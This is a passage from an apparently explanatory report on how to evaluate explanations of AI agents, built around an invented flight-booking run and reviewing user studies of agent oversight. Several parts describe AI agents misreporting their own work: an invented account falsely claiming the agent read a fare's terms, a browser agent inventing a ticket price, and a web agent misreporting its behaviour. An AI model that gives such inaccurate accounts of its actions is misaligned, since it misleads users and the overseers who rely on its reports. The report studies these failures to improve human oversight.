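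The finding is only partly relevant to agents. A recommender makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, so a fuller description of how it works can help with every later recommendation. The traveller is asking about one run, and describing the agent more fully is different from describing that run more fully. The study was also qualitative, so it can't show how much extra detail is worth including. It gives some support for mentioning the failed page, which Account 2 leaves out, but it doesn't help an assessor decide which of the 59 actions in a typical coding run to mention.

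Lage and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that points the opposite way. People in that study found it harder to simulate a model of house prices when the explanation was longer. The two results may be compatible because the tasks differ. Someone learning how a system works in general may need the extra detail, while someone working out one price has to search through it.

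Trust is a poor substitute for either kind of test. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Bussone and colleagues on software that advises doctors. Overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

### Policy graphs

A policy graph summarises many runs of an agent as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. An analyst chooses a few descriptions that people can understand, such as "a page has failed", and uses them to sort every recorded moment into a state. Counting gives P(s), the share of time spent in state s, and P(a, s′ | s), the probability that an agent in state s takes action a and ends in state s′. The method needs no access to the agent's internals, and each probability can be traced back to recorded events.

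Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, add goals to the graph. Their follow-up, *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), uses the same measures. The analyst proposes a "desire" d, which consists of an action a_d and the set of states S_d in which that action would fulfil the desire. The agent's "intention" in a state is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire from there:

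I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state in S_d, leaving out paths that fulfil the desire along the way. The method attributes the intention to the agent only if this probability reaches a commitment threshold C. With S(I_d) as the set of states that qualify, the two measures are:

interpretability: P(s ∈ S(I_d)) = Σ P(s), over all s in S(I_d)

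reliability: E(I_d(s)) = Σ I_d(s) × P(s) ÷ P(s ∈ S(I_d)), over all s in S(I_d)

Interpretability is the share of the time in which the method can attribute the intention. Reliability is the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the method has attributed it. (The 2025 paper includes states where I_d(s) equals C, while the 2024 paper's definition of S(I_d) requires a higher value. The 2024 paper also writes S_d for S(I_d) in its later equations.)

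Here is an invented graph for the flight agent, with the desire to book a fare whose refund it has confirmed:

| State | Share of time, P(s) | What happens next | I_d(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing: it has seen the fares | 0.50 | 30% confirms a refund, 50% a page fails, 20% stops | 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.45 |
| Failed: a terms page has failed | 0.25 | 40% opens another page and confirms a refund, 60% stops | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 |
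| Confirmed: it has confirmed a refund | 0.25 | 90% books, 10% stops | 0.90 |

At C = 0.5, only the Confirmed state qualifies. At C = 0.4, Listing qualifies too, and reliability is (0.90 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.50) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. At C = 0.3, all three states qualify.

| Threshold C | States with an attributed intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Confirmed | 0.25 | 0.90 |
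| 0.4 | Confirmed, Listing | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | all three | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Lowering the threshold, C, lets the method answer "what is it trying to do?" more often, but the agent then fulfils fewer of the intentions in those answers. The traveller asks about the moment after B's page failed, when the method can answer only if C is 0.36 or lower.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the measures on agents playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes and proposed desires such as adding an onion to a pot and serving soup. At C = 0.5, they could attribute an intention to one agent 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled that intention with 91% certainty. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in serving spent long periods apparently idle, and the researchers could attribute an intention to them only 15% of the time.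 An agent that acted at random also scored well on reliability, but only in states that made up less than 0.1% of its time, so neither measure is informative without the other.

A small change in the threshold can determine whether the method gives an answer. In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent stood in front of a finished pot with a dish in its hand, and its intention to serve soup was 0.505. At C = 0.5, the method reports that the agent intends to serve, but at C = 0.51 it gives no answer. The agent often gave up on serving at this point because its partner might be fetching a dish to serve the soup too.

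These papers use "interpretability" to mean coverage, or how often the method has an answer. This doesn't measure whether anyone understands the answer, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave human studies to future work. They argue that people will understand the explanations because people proposed the desires. That may be true of the analyst who wrote the desires, but not necessarily of the traveller.

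Coverage is also easy to inflate. A desire as vague as "take another action" would score close to 1 on both measures without explaining anything. The 2025 paper's claim that adding desires increases interpretability without affecting reliability holds for each existing desire, but not for the combined score, which uses the strongest intention in each state. If the agent with 77% coverage and 91% reliability gained a new desire that covered another 20% of its time at 60% reliability, its combined reliability would fall to about 85%.

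High reliability doesn't establish accuracy, and neither does a surrogate's agreement with the agent. The results also may not carry over easily to language-model agents, because researchers would have to reduce long stretches of text to a manageable set of states. The 2024 paper leaves even chess to future work because simplifying its states would lose essential information.

### Summaries, steps and reasons in long runs

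The raw log of the flight run contains every event, so it might seem the safest thing to give the traveller. But the traveller would have to find the failed request among the tool calls and timestamps, connect it to the fare listing and work out whether it mattered. Here is how the log compares with Account 3 on questions the traveller might ask:

| Question | Account 3 | Raw log |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a cheaper fare? | yes, B | yes, after comparing the prices |
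| How much cheaper? | not stated | £15 |
| Was B refundable? | not stated | marked refundable, but terms never seen |
| Did the agent try B's page again? | not stated | no, there is only one request |
| Why did it not book B? | the terms would not load | shows the failure, but not whether it was the reason |

Account 3 is much easier to follow and is the only one of the two that answers the last question. But it leaves out facts that could affect what the traveller does next. Adding "B was £15 cheaper and marked refundable" would fix the most important omissions in a few words, without introducing new concepts.

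For a longer run, a summary can leave out steps that don't matter to the question, while a step-by-step account lets the reader see where things went wrong. An explainer can offer both by starting with a short answer and letting the reader ask for more. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do this with three linked questions: what the agent intends, why it took a particular action, and how it plans to reach its goal. The answer to "how" lists each action with only the facts it changed, so it is much shorter than a full description of every state. For the flight, this might be "fares listed; B's terms failed; C's refund confirmed; C booked".

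The kind of explanation matters as well as the amount of detail. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of explaining why a cook puts a pot on the hob. "The pot was full of water and the hob was free" is true, but most people would expect to hear that the cook is making pasta. Citing the psychologist Bertram Malle, they report that about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour give the person's reasons, meaning what the person intended and how the action would help. The rest explain where those reasons came from or what made the action possible.

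A policy graph can produce goal-based reasons by checking whether an action makes the goal more likely:

Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

In the invented graph, an agent that opens another page after a failure always reaches the Confirmed state, which raises the probability of a booking from 0.36 to 0.90. The explanation would be that the agent opened C's terms because this brought it closer to booking a fare with a confirmed refund.

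Winikoff and colleagues, whose scoresheet lists beliefs, goals and values as separate concepts, found that explanations citing a single factor are too short. For the flight, the three kinds of reason might be:

- *Belief*: B's terms would not load.
- *Goal*: the traveller wanted a refundable fare.
- *Value*: a confirmed refund mattered more than saving £15.

The belief alone doesn't explain why a page that failed to load should rule out a fare. Account 3 hints at the goal by adding that the agent could confirm C's refund, but it leaves out the value. A fuller version might read: "You asked for a refundable fare. B was £15 cheaper, but its terms would not load, and I put a confirmed refund ahead of the saving." A reader who would have taken the risk can then see where they disagree with the agent.

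Each extra reason is also another claim to check. The log supports the belief, and the traveller's request supports the goal. The value is harder to check, because the agent may never have weighed £15 against the risk of losing the refund. Testing it would require replays where B's terms still fail but the saving rises from £15 to £50 or £100. Unless the agent's choices support the value, the assessor should prefer the explanation without it, even if readers find that version less satisfying.

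## Measuring usefulness: what the reader can do with the explanation

A traveller can understand every word of an explanation and be no better off. Usefulness is the difference the explanation makes to a stated task:

usefulness for a task = performance with the explanation − performance without it

The result applies only to that task. Account 3 might help the traveller decide whether to look at B again, but it wouldn't help a developer work out why B's page failed.

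The comparison group matters because people can often do a task fairly well without an explanation, by watching the agent or using common sense. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a group with no explanation in every study. They add that this group could sometimes get a plain description of the agent's next action, which would show whether giving reasons adds anything to the description.

They want to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change what people do. This is a weaker requirement than usefulness. Account 1 could change what the traveller does by persuading them not to bother with B, and so leave them worse off.

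### Choosing a task

Gyevnar and Towers describe tasks for two purposes: debugging an agent and working alongside one. The flight examples here are invented.

| Task | In the flight run | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | B's terms have failed to load. What will the agent do now? | easy to check; suits most environments | sometimes easy to guess; awkward with very many possible actions; reveals little about a long run |
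| Predict the sub-goal | Is the agent trying to confirm a refund, compare prices or pay? | reveals more about long runs | no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Identify the goal | Does it want the cheapest fare, the shortest flight or the best seat? | easy to score; holds up when the environment varies | needs several agents with different goals |
| Find a change that would alter the action | What would have made it book B? | easy to check by running the agent | finding the *smallest* such change takes a lot of computation |
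| Complete a joint task | Do the traveller and the agent plan a trip within budget? | usually easy to score | people may succeed without the explanation |
| Avoid conflict | Do they both book the same leg? | a practical problem | hard to measure |
| Time taken | How long does any of this take? | easy to measure | very noisy; speed need not reflect a good explanation |

Gyevnar and Towers had in mind trained game-players and robots, which researchers can give different goals by changing the reward. With a language-model agent, an assessor could use different hidden instructions instead. Sub-goals take more work, because someone has to label them in the run by hand. To measure conflict, the assessor would count how often the partners miscommunicate, attempt the same job or get in each other's way.

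Most users of an agent must decide whether to accept what it has done. The list has no separate measure for this decision, though studies of people supervising agents usually test it.

### When the explanation contains the answer

If an explanation says "I will open C's terms next", anyone who reads it can predict the next action, so their score shows only that they read it. The goal test has the same problem if the explanation states the goal. So does the test in which readers look for a change that would alter the action, because many counterfactual explanations describe such a change.

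Removing the answer from the explanation fixes the test but may remove the part that users need most. Gyevnar and Towers accept that some tasks therefore rule out some kinds of explanation. Sub-goal prediction allows more kinds, since an explanation can include the next action and the final goal without revealing the step between them. Another solution is to explain one run and ask about a different one. The search-and-rescue study used a mild version of this, in which 29 people read an explanation of one move and predicted the next.

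A result can still have value despite a leak. If a developer has to fix a fault and the explanation gives the right fix, the developer benefits. But the test can't show whether the developer understood the fault or would have noticed if the suggested fix had been wrong.

### Identifying the goal of a game-playing agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the goal test with 100 people. (XRL is explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to explain agents that learn by trial and error.) They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each agent had a different goal:

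- *Eat Dots*: +1 for each dot
- *Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts*: +1 for each energy pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while a pill makes it edible
- *Survive*: +0.5 for every time step alive
- *Lose a Life*: −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent learns to die quickly

Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. "Confident" in the table covers answers marked confident or very confident.

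| What the explanation showed | Correct | Share of answers given confidently | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| a sentence giving its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
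| a saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The 34.9% figure overstates how useful the reward forecast was. *Lose a Life* was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. They identified it 50.5% of the time and averaged about 30% on the other three goals. Someone who looked only at the sign and guessed among the other three goals would have scored 33% on those and 50% overall. If the researchers had rewarded this agent for dying instead of penalising it for staying alive, the sign would not have distinguished its goal from the others.

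The next-action sentences had one good result, 46.5% on *Survive*. But participants chose *Survive* for 36% of all questions with these sentences, so part of that score probably reflects a preference for that answer. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, participants most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots.

The video was clearly the best of the four, but it also showed the agent pursuing its goal. The study had no group without an explanation, such as one that watched an ordinary clip, so we can't tell how much the method added to watching the agent play. Even with the video, accuracy ranged from 69.3% on *Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts* to 40.5% on *Eat Dots*, which people confused with the former.

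Participants were badly overconfident. When they were "very confident" after reading a next-action sentence, they were right 20.8% of the time. They said they understood the agent's goal almost as well from these sentences as from the videos, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the sentences. Towers and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confidence and accuracy, and no correlation between accuracy and people's ratings of how easy the task was or how well they understood. Each person answered only four questions per method, so individual scores are noisy, which would weaken any correlation. But noise can't explain why people rated their understanding nearly the same for sentences and videos when their accuracy differed so much.

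The time people took was not much more informative. People who spent longer on the questions overall were somewhat more accurate (correlation 0.325), but response times differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers for only one of the four methods.

### Finding out why an agent failed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) gave 70 people a debugging task. A simulated robot had learned to make coffee in a fixed kitchen, and the researchers then moved, removed or blocked an object so that it failed. The recipes used ingredients such as lava so that common sense wouldn't help. Participants had to identify the object from four options and what had happened to it from another four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

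The 33 people in the control group saw a video and four snapshots of the run. The other 37 also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action. The images came from a "reverse world model", which predicts an earlier state from a later one and the action between them.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with the images | Correct without |
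|---|---|---|
| removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| all four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The two groups took about the same time, 3.55 and 3.68 minutes per scenario. The study gives strong evidence that the images helped with this task, but the task suited them unusually well. The agent had only seen the original kitchen, so an image of what it expected was close to an image of that kitchen. Participants could spot what had changed by comparing pictures. Giving a third group a photograph of the original kitchen would show whether the agent's expectations added anything. Singh and colleagues say they overfitted the agents on purpose to get clear failures. An agent trained in many kitchens might fail for reasons that no single image could show.

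An earlier experiment in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reduced the leak by explaining one episode and asking about the next. The method trains a separate model for each source of reward alongside the agent. Comparing these models along two routes can produce an explanation that one route passes "dangerous blue obstacles" and the other "feels safer". 81 people watched an agent cross a grid to a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but participants weren't told which. They predicted whether the agent would go up or down, saw the answer, and read an explanation if their group had one. The researchers rigged the first episode so that everyone was wrong, then counted how many people got both of the next two right.

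| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| experiential | 85.7% |
| average expected reward for each route | 66.7% |
| heatmap of expected reward | 63.2% |
| none | 55.0% |

Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, but 55% of the people with no explanation got both right, probably because they had learned from the first episode. Without this group for comparison, even the heatmap would have seemed to help. Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. With about 20 people per group, the study can't establish that experiential explanations are better than the other two kinds. The researchers also applied the method to a more complex game but tested it there only by computer.

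A larger study shows how the form of an explanation can reveal the outcome. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) asked 270 people to predict what a navigating agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. Some saw estimates of reward and risk at single moments, some saw a graph of the agent's overall behaviour, and some saw a graph that included the estimates. For agents under attack with no protection, people were right 48.1% of the time with the momentary estimates and 60.4% with either graph. People were also asked which of two agents was safer. *xSRL* suggests that the graphs helped with this because they showed whether the agent had succeeded or failed. If so, people could find the answer in the graph without understanding the agent's decisions. The study had no group without an explanation either.

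### People supervising language-model agents

Few experiments, all small, have tested explanations on people who supervise agents that use tools or browse the web. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, asked ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs to work out why a coding agent had failed and suggest a fix. Each person saw one failure as a raw log, one as a log with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with a structured report. The report contained a diagram of the run, the cause of the failure and recommended fixes.

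| | Raw log | Log and chatbot | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: minutes to understand | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Developers: cause identified | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: quality of fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Others: minutes to understand | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Others: cause identified | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: quality of fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

People in the test had to give a cause and a fix, and the report gave them both. The reviewers who scored the fixes noticed that the report's recommendations had directly shaped them. This still helps when the report is right, but the system that classifies failures for the report got 6 of 32 wrong. A test that included those cases could show whether developers notice a wrong diagnosis or repeat it. Developers' average confidence rose from 3.2 with the raw log to 6.1 with the report on a 7-point scale, which suggests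 that many might not question it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem more directly in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right figure.

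The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks also differed between the summaries, so these figures are only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the flight run would have the same problem, because searching, checking terms, confirming a refund and booking all sound sensible.

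The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full log. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the evidence. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
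| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper's averages imply the second row, though the paper doesn't highlight it. The new interface didn't help people catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary log. People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but they were more confident in accepting them with the new one.

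The ticks may be part of the reason, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. They wrote the annotations by hand to match the agent's own log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. With only 12 participants, the results are uncertain, and even the time saving could be due to chance. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which would make any two interfaces look more alike. People who supervise agents at work are unlikely to check so thoroughly.

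People can misread the log, so giving them more of it isn't an easy solution. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a participant who mistook text about a web page's structure for the agent's reasoning, and then gave a wrong account of what the agent had done. Relying on the agent's own report is also risky. In *ReUseIt* (2025), some users lost trust in a web agent when it misreported its behaviour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short video replays. That would help with Account 1, because readers could quickly see from a screenshot of B's error page that the account is wrong.

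### Catching errors or accepting more

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines overreliance to include accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, and too much trust can lead to overreliance.

The evidence is better for single answers from AI systems than for agents. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large 2025 experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Overreliance was lower when the system gave sources or when an incorrect explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

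An explanation can look useful even if it only makes people accept more of an agent's outputs, right or wrong. Suppose people accept 60% of an agent's bookings without an explanation and 80% with one, whether or not the booking is right. If 90% of the bookings are right, the share of correct decisions rises from 58% to 74%, although the explanation hasn't helped anyone tell a good booking from a bad one. If only half of the bookings are right, the share stays at 50%. An assessor should therefore include plenty of wrong outputs and report acceptance of right and wrong ones separately.

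*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people changed their initial choice after seeing an AI's suggestion. When their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, people with experience of AI switched 32.3% of the time, and others 40.2%. When their first choice was wrong and the AI was right, experienced people switched 47.1% of the time, and others 51.0%. Experienced people were therefore less likely to follow the AI's suggestion, whether it was wrong or right.

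*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment with 400 people that tested three ways to make people more cautious: a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only hinted at the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI at the right times. Some people became more confident after making a poor decision.

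### Whether an inaccurate explanation can be useful

Like a surrogate, an inaccurate explanation can still predict what an agent does. For example, "it books the cheapest fare with a confirmed refund" can predict the usual bookings of an agent that actually books the last fare it opened. A traveller who only wants a rough idea of what the agent will spend is better off with this explanation than with none.

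The same explanation could cost a traveller money if they used it to control the agent. They might tell the agent to read every fare's terms before booking, expecting it to pick the cheapest refundable one, but it would book whichever fare it opened last. An inaccurate explanation is most dangerous when the reader relies on it in a situation where nobody has tested its predictions, or uses it to change what the agent does. The danger is much smaller when the reader can check each result and easily undo mistakes.

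Readers may not notice that an explanation is inaccurate. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI's decision is right but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubt the decision. This does little harm to the decision at hand, but it may leave them with a false idea of how the system works that they may rely on next time.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee usefulness either. In the Ms. Pacman study, people who read sentences describing the agent's next action were barely better than chance at identifying its goal.

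### Testing the accounts of the flight run

After reading Account 3, the traveller can open B's page and try again. If the terms confirm a refund, they can book B and cancel C. Account 2 gives them no reason to do this, and Account 1 makes it look like a waste of time.

To test this, an assessor needs some bookings where the traveller should check B again and some where they shouldn't. In half the runs, B's page fails and B is in fact refundable. In the other half, B's page loads and its terms rule out a refund, so C is the right choice. An explainer in the style of Account 1 would give the same account both times: "I read the terms of B and C and booked C, the cheapest refundable fare." This is true only when B's page loads, and the reader can't tell whether it did. Account 2 also reads the same in both cases. When the page loads, an explainer in the style of Account 3 would change its account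 to "B was cheaper, but its terms ruled out a refund, so I booked C."

Here are invented results for 40 travellers per group, 20 for each kind of run:

| What travellers get | Check B when its page failed | Check B when its terms ruled out a refund | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| booking confirmation only | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| confirmation and "cheaper fares may exist" | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
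| Account 1 style | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| Account 2 style | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| Account 3 style | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 35 of 40 |

For this task, the usefulness of the Account 3 style is 35/40 − 20/40, or 0.375, and the others score zero. The general warning makes many more people check B, but just as many people check when doing so is pointless. Counting right decisions also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, though they may not be. Opening a page needlessly takes the traveller a minute, while failing to check B costs them £15, or less if cancelling C carries a fee.

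## Ratings, model judges and the overall verdict

Replays, comprehension tests and decision tasks all take time, so many researchers instead ask people or a language model to rate explanations. But it is often unclear which of the four criteria these ratings measure.

### Two ways to rate an explanation

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers two instruments with similar content. Researchers who did not build the system use the *goodness checklist* to judge, out of context, whether an explanation has the properties of a good one, such as clarity and precision. People who have just used the system complete the *satisfaction scale*, which measures how well they feel they understand the system, with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works seems complete."

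Hoffman and colleagues chose the statements by asking 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers which of nine candidates were essential or useful. They set aside a statement about irrelevant details, which many people found confusing. Answers to the scale were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect consistency).

A scale can produce consistent answers without distinguishing good explanations from bad ones. In a test of whether this scale could, eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good versions averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, with p just under 0.08. The paper gives the test statistic as 0.455, which doesn't fit that p-value, but 4.55 would. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. The scale can probably detect a deliberately bad explanation like these,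 but it may miss the fault in Account 1 of the flight run, which is fluent and relevant and mainly goes wrong in one false claim.

Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024), in *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, built a six-dimension scale. Completeness, soundness and causability make up perceived fidelity, while clarity, compactness and comprehensibility make up perceived interpretability. The last column of the table, which is not part of their scale, lists what a rater would need to answer properly about the flight run.

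| Dimension | What it asks | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does it include all the relevant information? | the log |
| Soundness | Is it true? | the log |
| Causability | Does it give the reasons for what happened? | replays, to know whether they are the real reasons |
| Clarity | Is it unambiguous? | the explanation |
| Compactness | Is it simple and short? | the explanation |
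| Comprehensibility | Does it fit the rater's understanding of the problem and how to react? | the explanation and the rater's own views |

Fahland and colleagues wrote five statements for each dimension, and five each for curiosity and trust, which they expected to influence the ratings. Three panels of five judges sorted the statements into categories, and the researchers reworded the ambiguous ones after each round. They kept the best three per category. Judges sorted the final compactness statements correctly 82% of the time, but the comprehensibility ones only 47%. In the survey, compactness was the least consistent dimension, with an alpha of 0.49. Alpha was 0.81 for fidelity as a whole and 0.80 for interpretability as a whole.

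### Whether fidelity costs interpretability

Fahland and colleagues used the scale to test whether GPT-4 explains a business process better when given more information about it. They analysed ratings from 47 people on three cases: a late pizza, slow parking fines and loan approval times. For each case, one group read an explanation GPT-4 wrote with an extra input, and the other group read one it wrote without that input. The extra input was either the order of the process's steps or a map of which steps caused delays in others. Everyone also saw a correct explanation written by the researchers and rated GPT-4's against it from 1 to 7.

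| Case | Extra input | Fidelity, without and with | p | Interpretability, without and with | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pizza | order of steps | 3.86, 4.44 | 0.12 | 4.16, 3.98 | 0.51 |
| Parking fines | causal map | 3.23, 3.71 | 0.107 | 3.63, 2.56 | < 0.001 |
| Loan approval | causal map | 3.62, 4.05 | 0.16 | 3.25, 3.31 | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that the extra input makes explanations seem more faithful but less interpretable. The evidence for this trade-off is thin. Fidelity rose in all three cases, but none of the rises was significant on its own. Interpretability fell significantly only for parking fines, and it rose slightly for loans. The paper also contradicts itself about which group got the causal map for parking fines. The table above follows the version that fits the paper's conclusion. Under the other version, the map made the explanation seem less faithful and easier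 to understand.

Fahland and colleagues report significant effects in every case after adjusting for trust and curiosity. However, those tests cover the whole statistical model, including trust itself, so they can be significant even if the extra input had no effect. For loans, the adjusted interpretability scores were practically the same (3.27 and 3.31), yet the test gives p < 0.001.

A longer causal explanation may well be harder to follow, as the earlier experiments on new concepts suggest. But an assessor shouldn't assume that improving an explanation in one respect must make it worse in another.

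*Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (Limonad, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) reused the scale to choose a model for explaining tax-refund decisions. Each of 128 people rated two explanations, again alongside a correct version. The explanations covered an application with missing income statements, a refund $100 short and an application that seemed stuck.

| Model | Fidelity, adjusted | Interpretability, adjusted |
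|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 (8B) | 4.81 | 4.55 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 4.95 | 4.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 4.37 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 4.18 | 4.30 |

The only clear difference was in fidelity, between Llama and Flan. The scale could identify a weak model but not rank the other three. Even if the differences among those three were real, the winner would depend on how the criteria were weighted. Llama beats Granite only if fidelity counts for more than about 59% of the total. Limonad and colleagues accept that the final choice depends on such weights, which may not be straightforward to set.

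Trust predicted the ratings far better than any other measured variable, with an effect size (η²) of about 0.5 for both fidelity and interpretability. But the trust statements in the original scale include "I have confidence in the explanations generated by the LLM tool", which is close to a rating of the explanation. Some of the correlation therefore comes from overlap between the two measures, so it doesn't necessarily mean that trusting people give high marks to anything. Because of this overlap, adjusting for trust may remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

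### The limit of ratings

People in both studies had a correct explanation to compare with, so their fidelity ratings had some basis. The traveller has no such explanation. To someone who can't see the log, Account 1 is probably the most reassuring of the three, and it could easily get the highest marks for completeness and soundness, but those marks would measure plausibility. Nothing in the search-and-rescue study suggests that readers can be relied on to notice invented facts, either.

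Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues state more broadly, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, that neither users' perceptions nor their performance can establish that an explanation is faithful. Even an inaccurate explanation can improve users' performance.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to usefulness. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people work out the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their state pensions. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third also got explanations with new information about how the answers were calculated. Another third got "placebic" explanations, which sounded explanatory but added no information, and the rest got none. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

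People who read the informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who read the empty ones (p = 0.0025), yet people rated the two kinds as equally satisfying. The empty explanations were no better than having no explanation. Compared with having no explanation, the informative ones did not clearly reduce error (p = 0.073), but people who read them earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy (p = 0.036).

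Adding more rating scales may not help much. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for completeness, consistency, trust, fairness and other qualities, and most of the ratings rose and fell together. Explanations may really be good or bad in several ways at once, or people may form one overall impression and repeat it on every scale. In the second case, six scores contain little more evidence than one.

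Ratings are still useful because readers are the best judges of whether a sentence is ambiguous or irritating, and a low score is a good reason to investigate. An assessor can also make soundness ratings meaningful by giving raters the log, or a reference that someone has checked against it.

### Asking a model to rate explanations

Vineis and colleagues had both people and a language model, Muse Spark 1.2, rate the prose explanations. People rated three kinds of explanation for the 32 hand-annotated runs: those written from the staged report, those written from the single-prompt report, and those a model wrote directly from the log. Raters used four-point scales for exhaustiveness, writing quality and overall quality, and a three-point scale for faithfulness. The table gives the percentage of positive ratings, counting "partially agree" as positive for faithfulness. To rate faithfulness,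 people compared the explanation with the log, while the model compared it with the staged report.

| Explanation written from | Number | Exhaustive: people, judge | Well written: people, judge | Good overall: people, judge | Faithful: people, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| staged report | 32 | 94, 94 | 94, 100 | 97, 91 | 100, 97 |
| single-prompt report | 31 | 48, 71 | 87, 100 | 55, 68 | 87, 48 |
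| log, directly | 23 | 70, 100 | 57, 48 | 22, 83 | 48, 26 |

The gap between people and the model judge is widest on the overall quality of explanations written directly from the log. People approved of 22% of them and the judge 83%. The judge rated all of these explanations as exhaustive, including the seven that people had found lacking, though it was slightly harsher than people on the writing. Vineis and colleagues suggest that people and the model may give different weight to fluency, apparent completeness and evidence from the log.

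The model judge agreed with people on the overall quality of 67% of the 86 explanations, but it did badly on the cases that matter, identifying only 11 of the 33 explanations that people rated poor overall. An assessor should always report the share of poor explanations identified separately, because a judge that approves of everything can score high agreement when most explanations are good.

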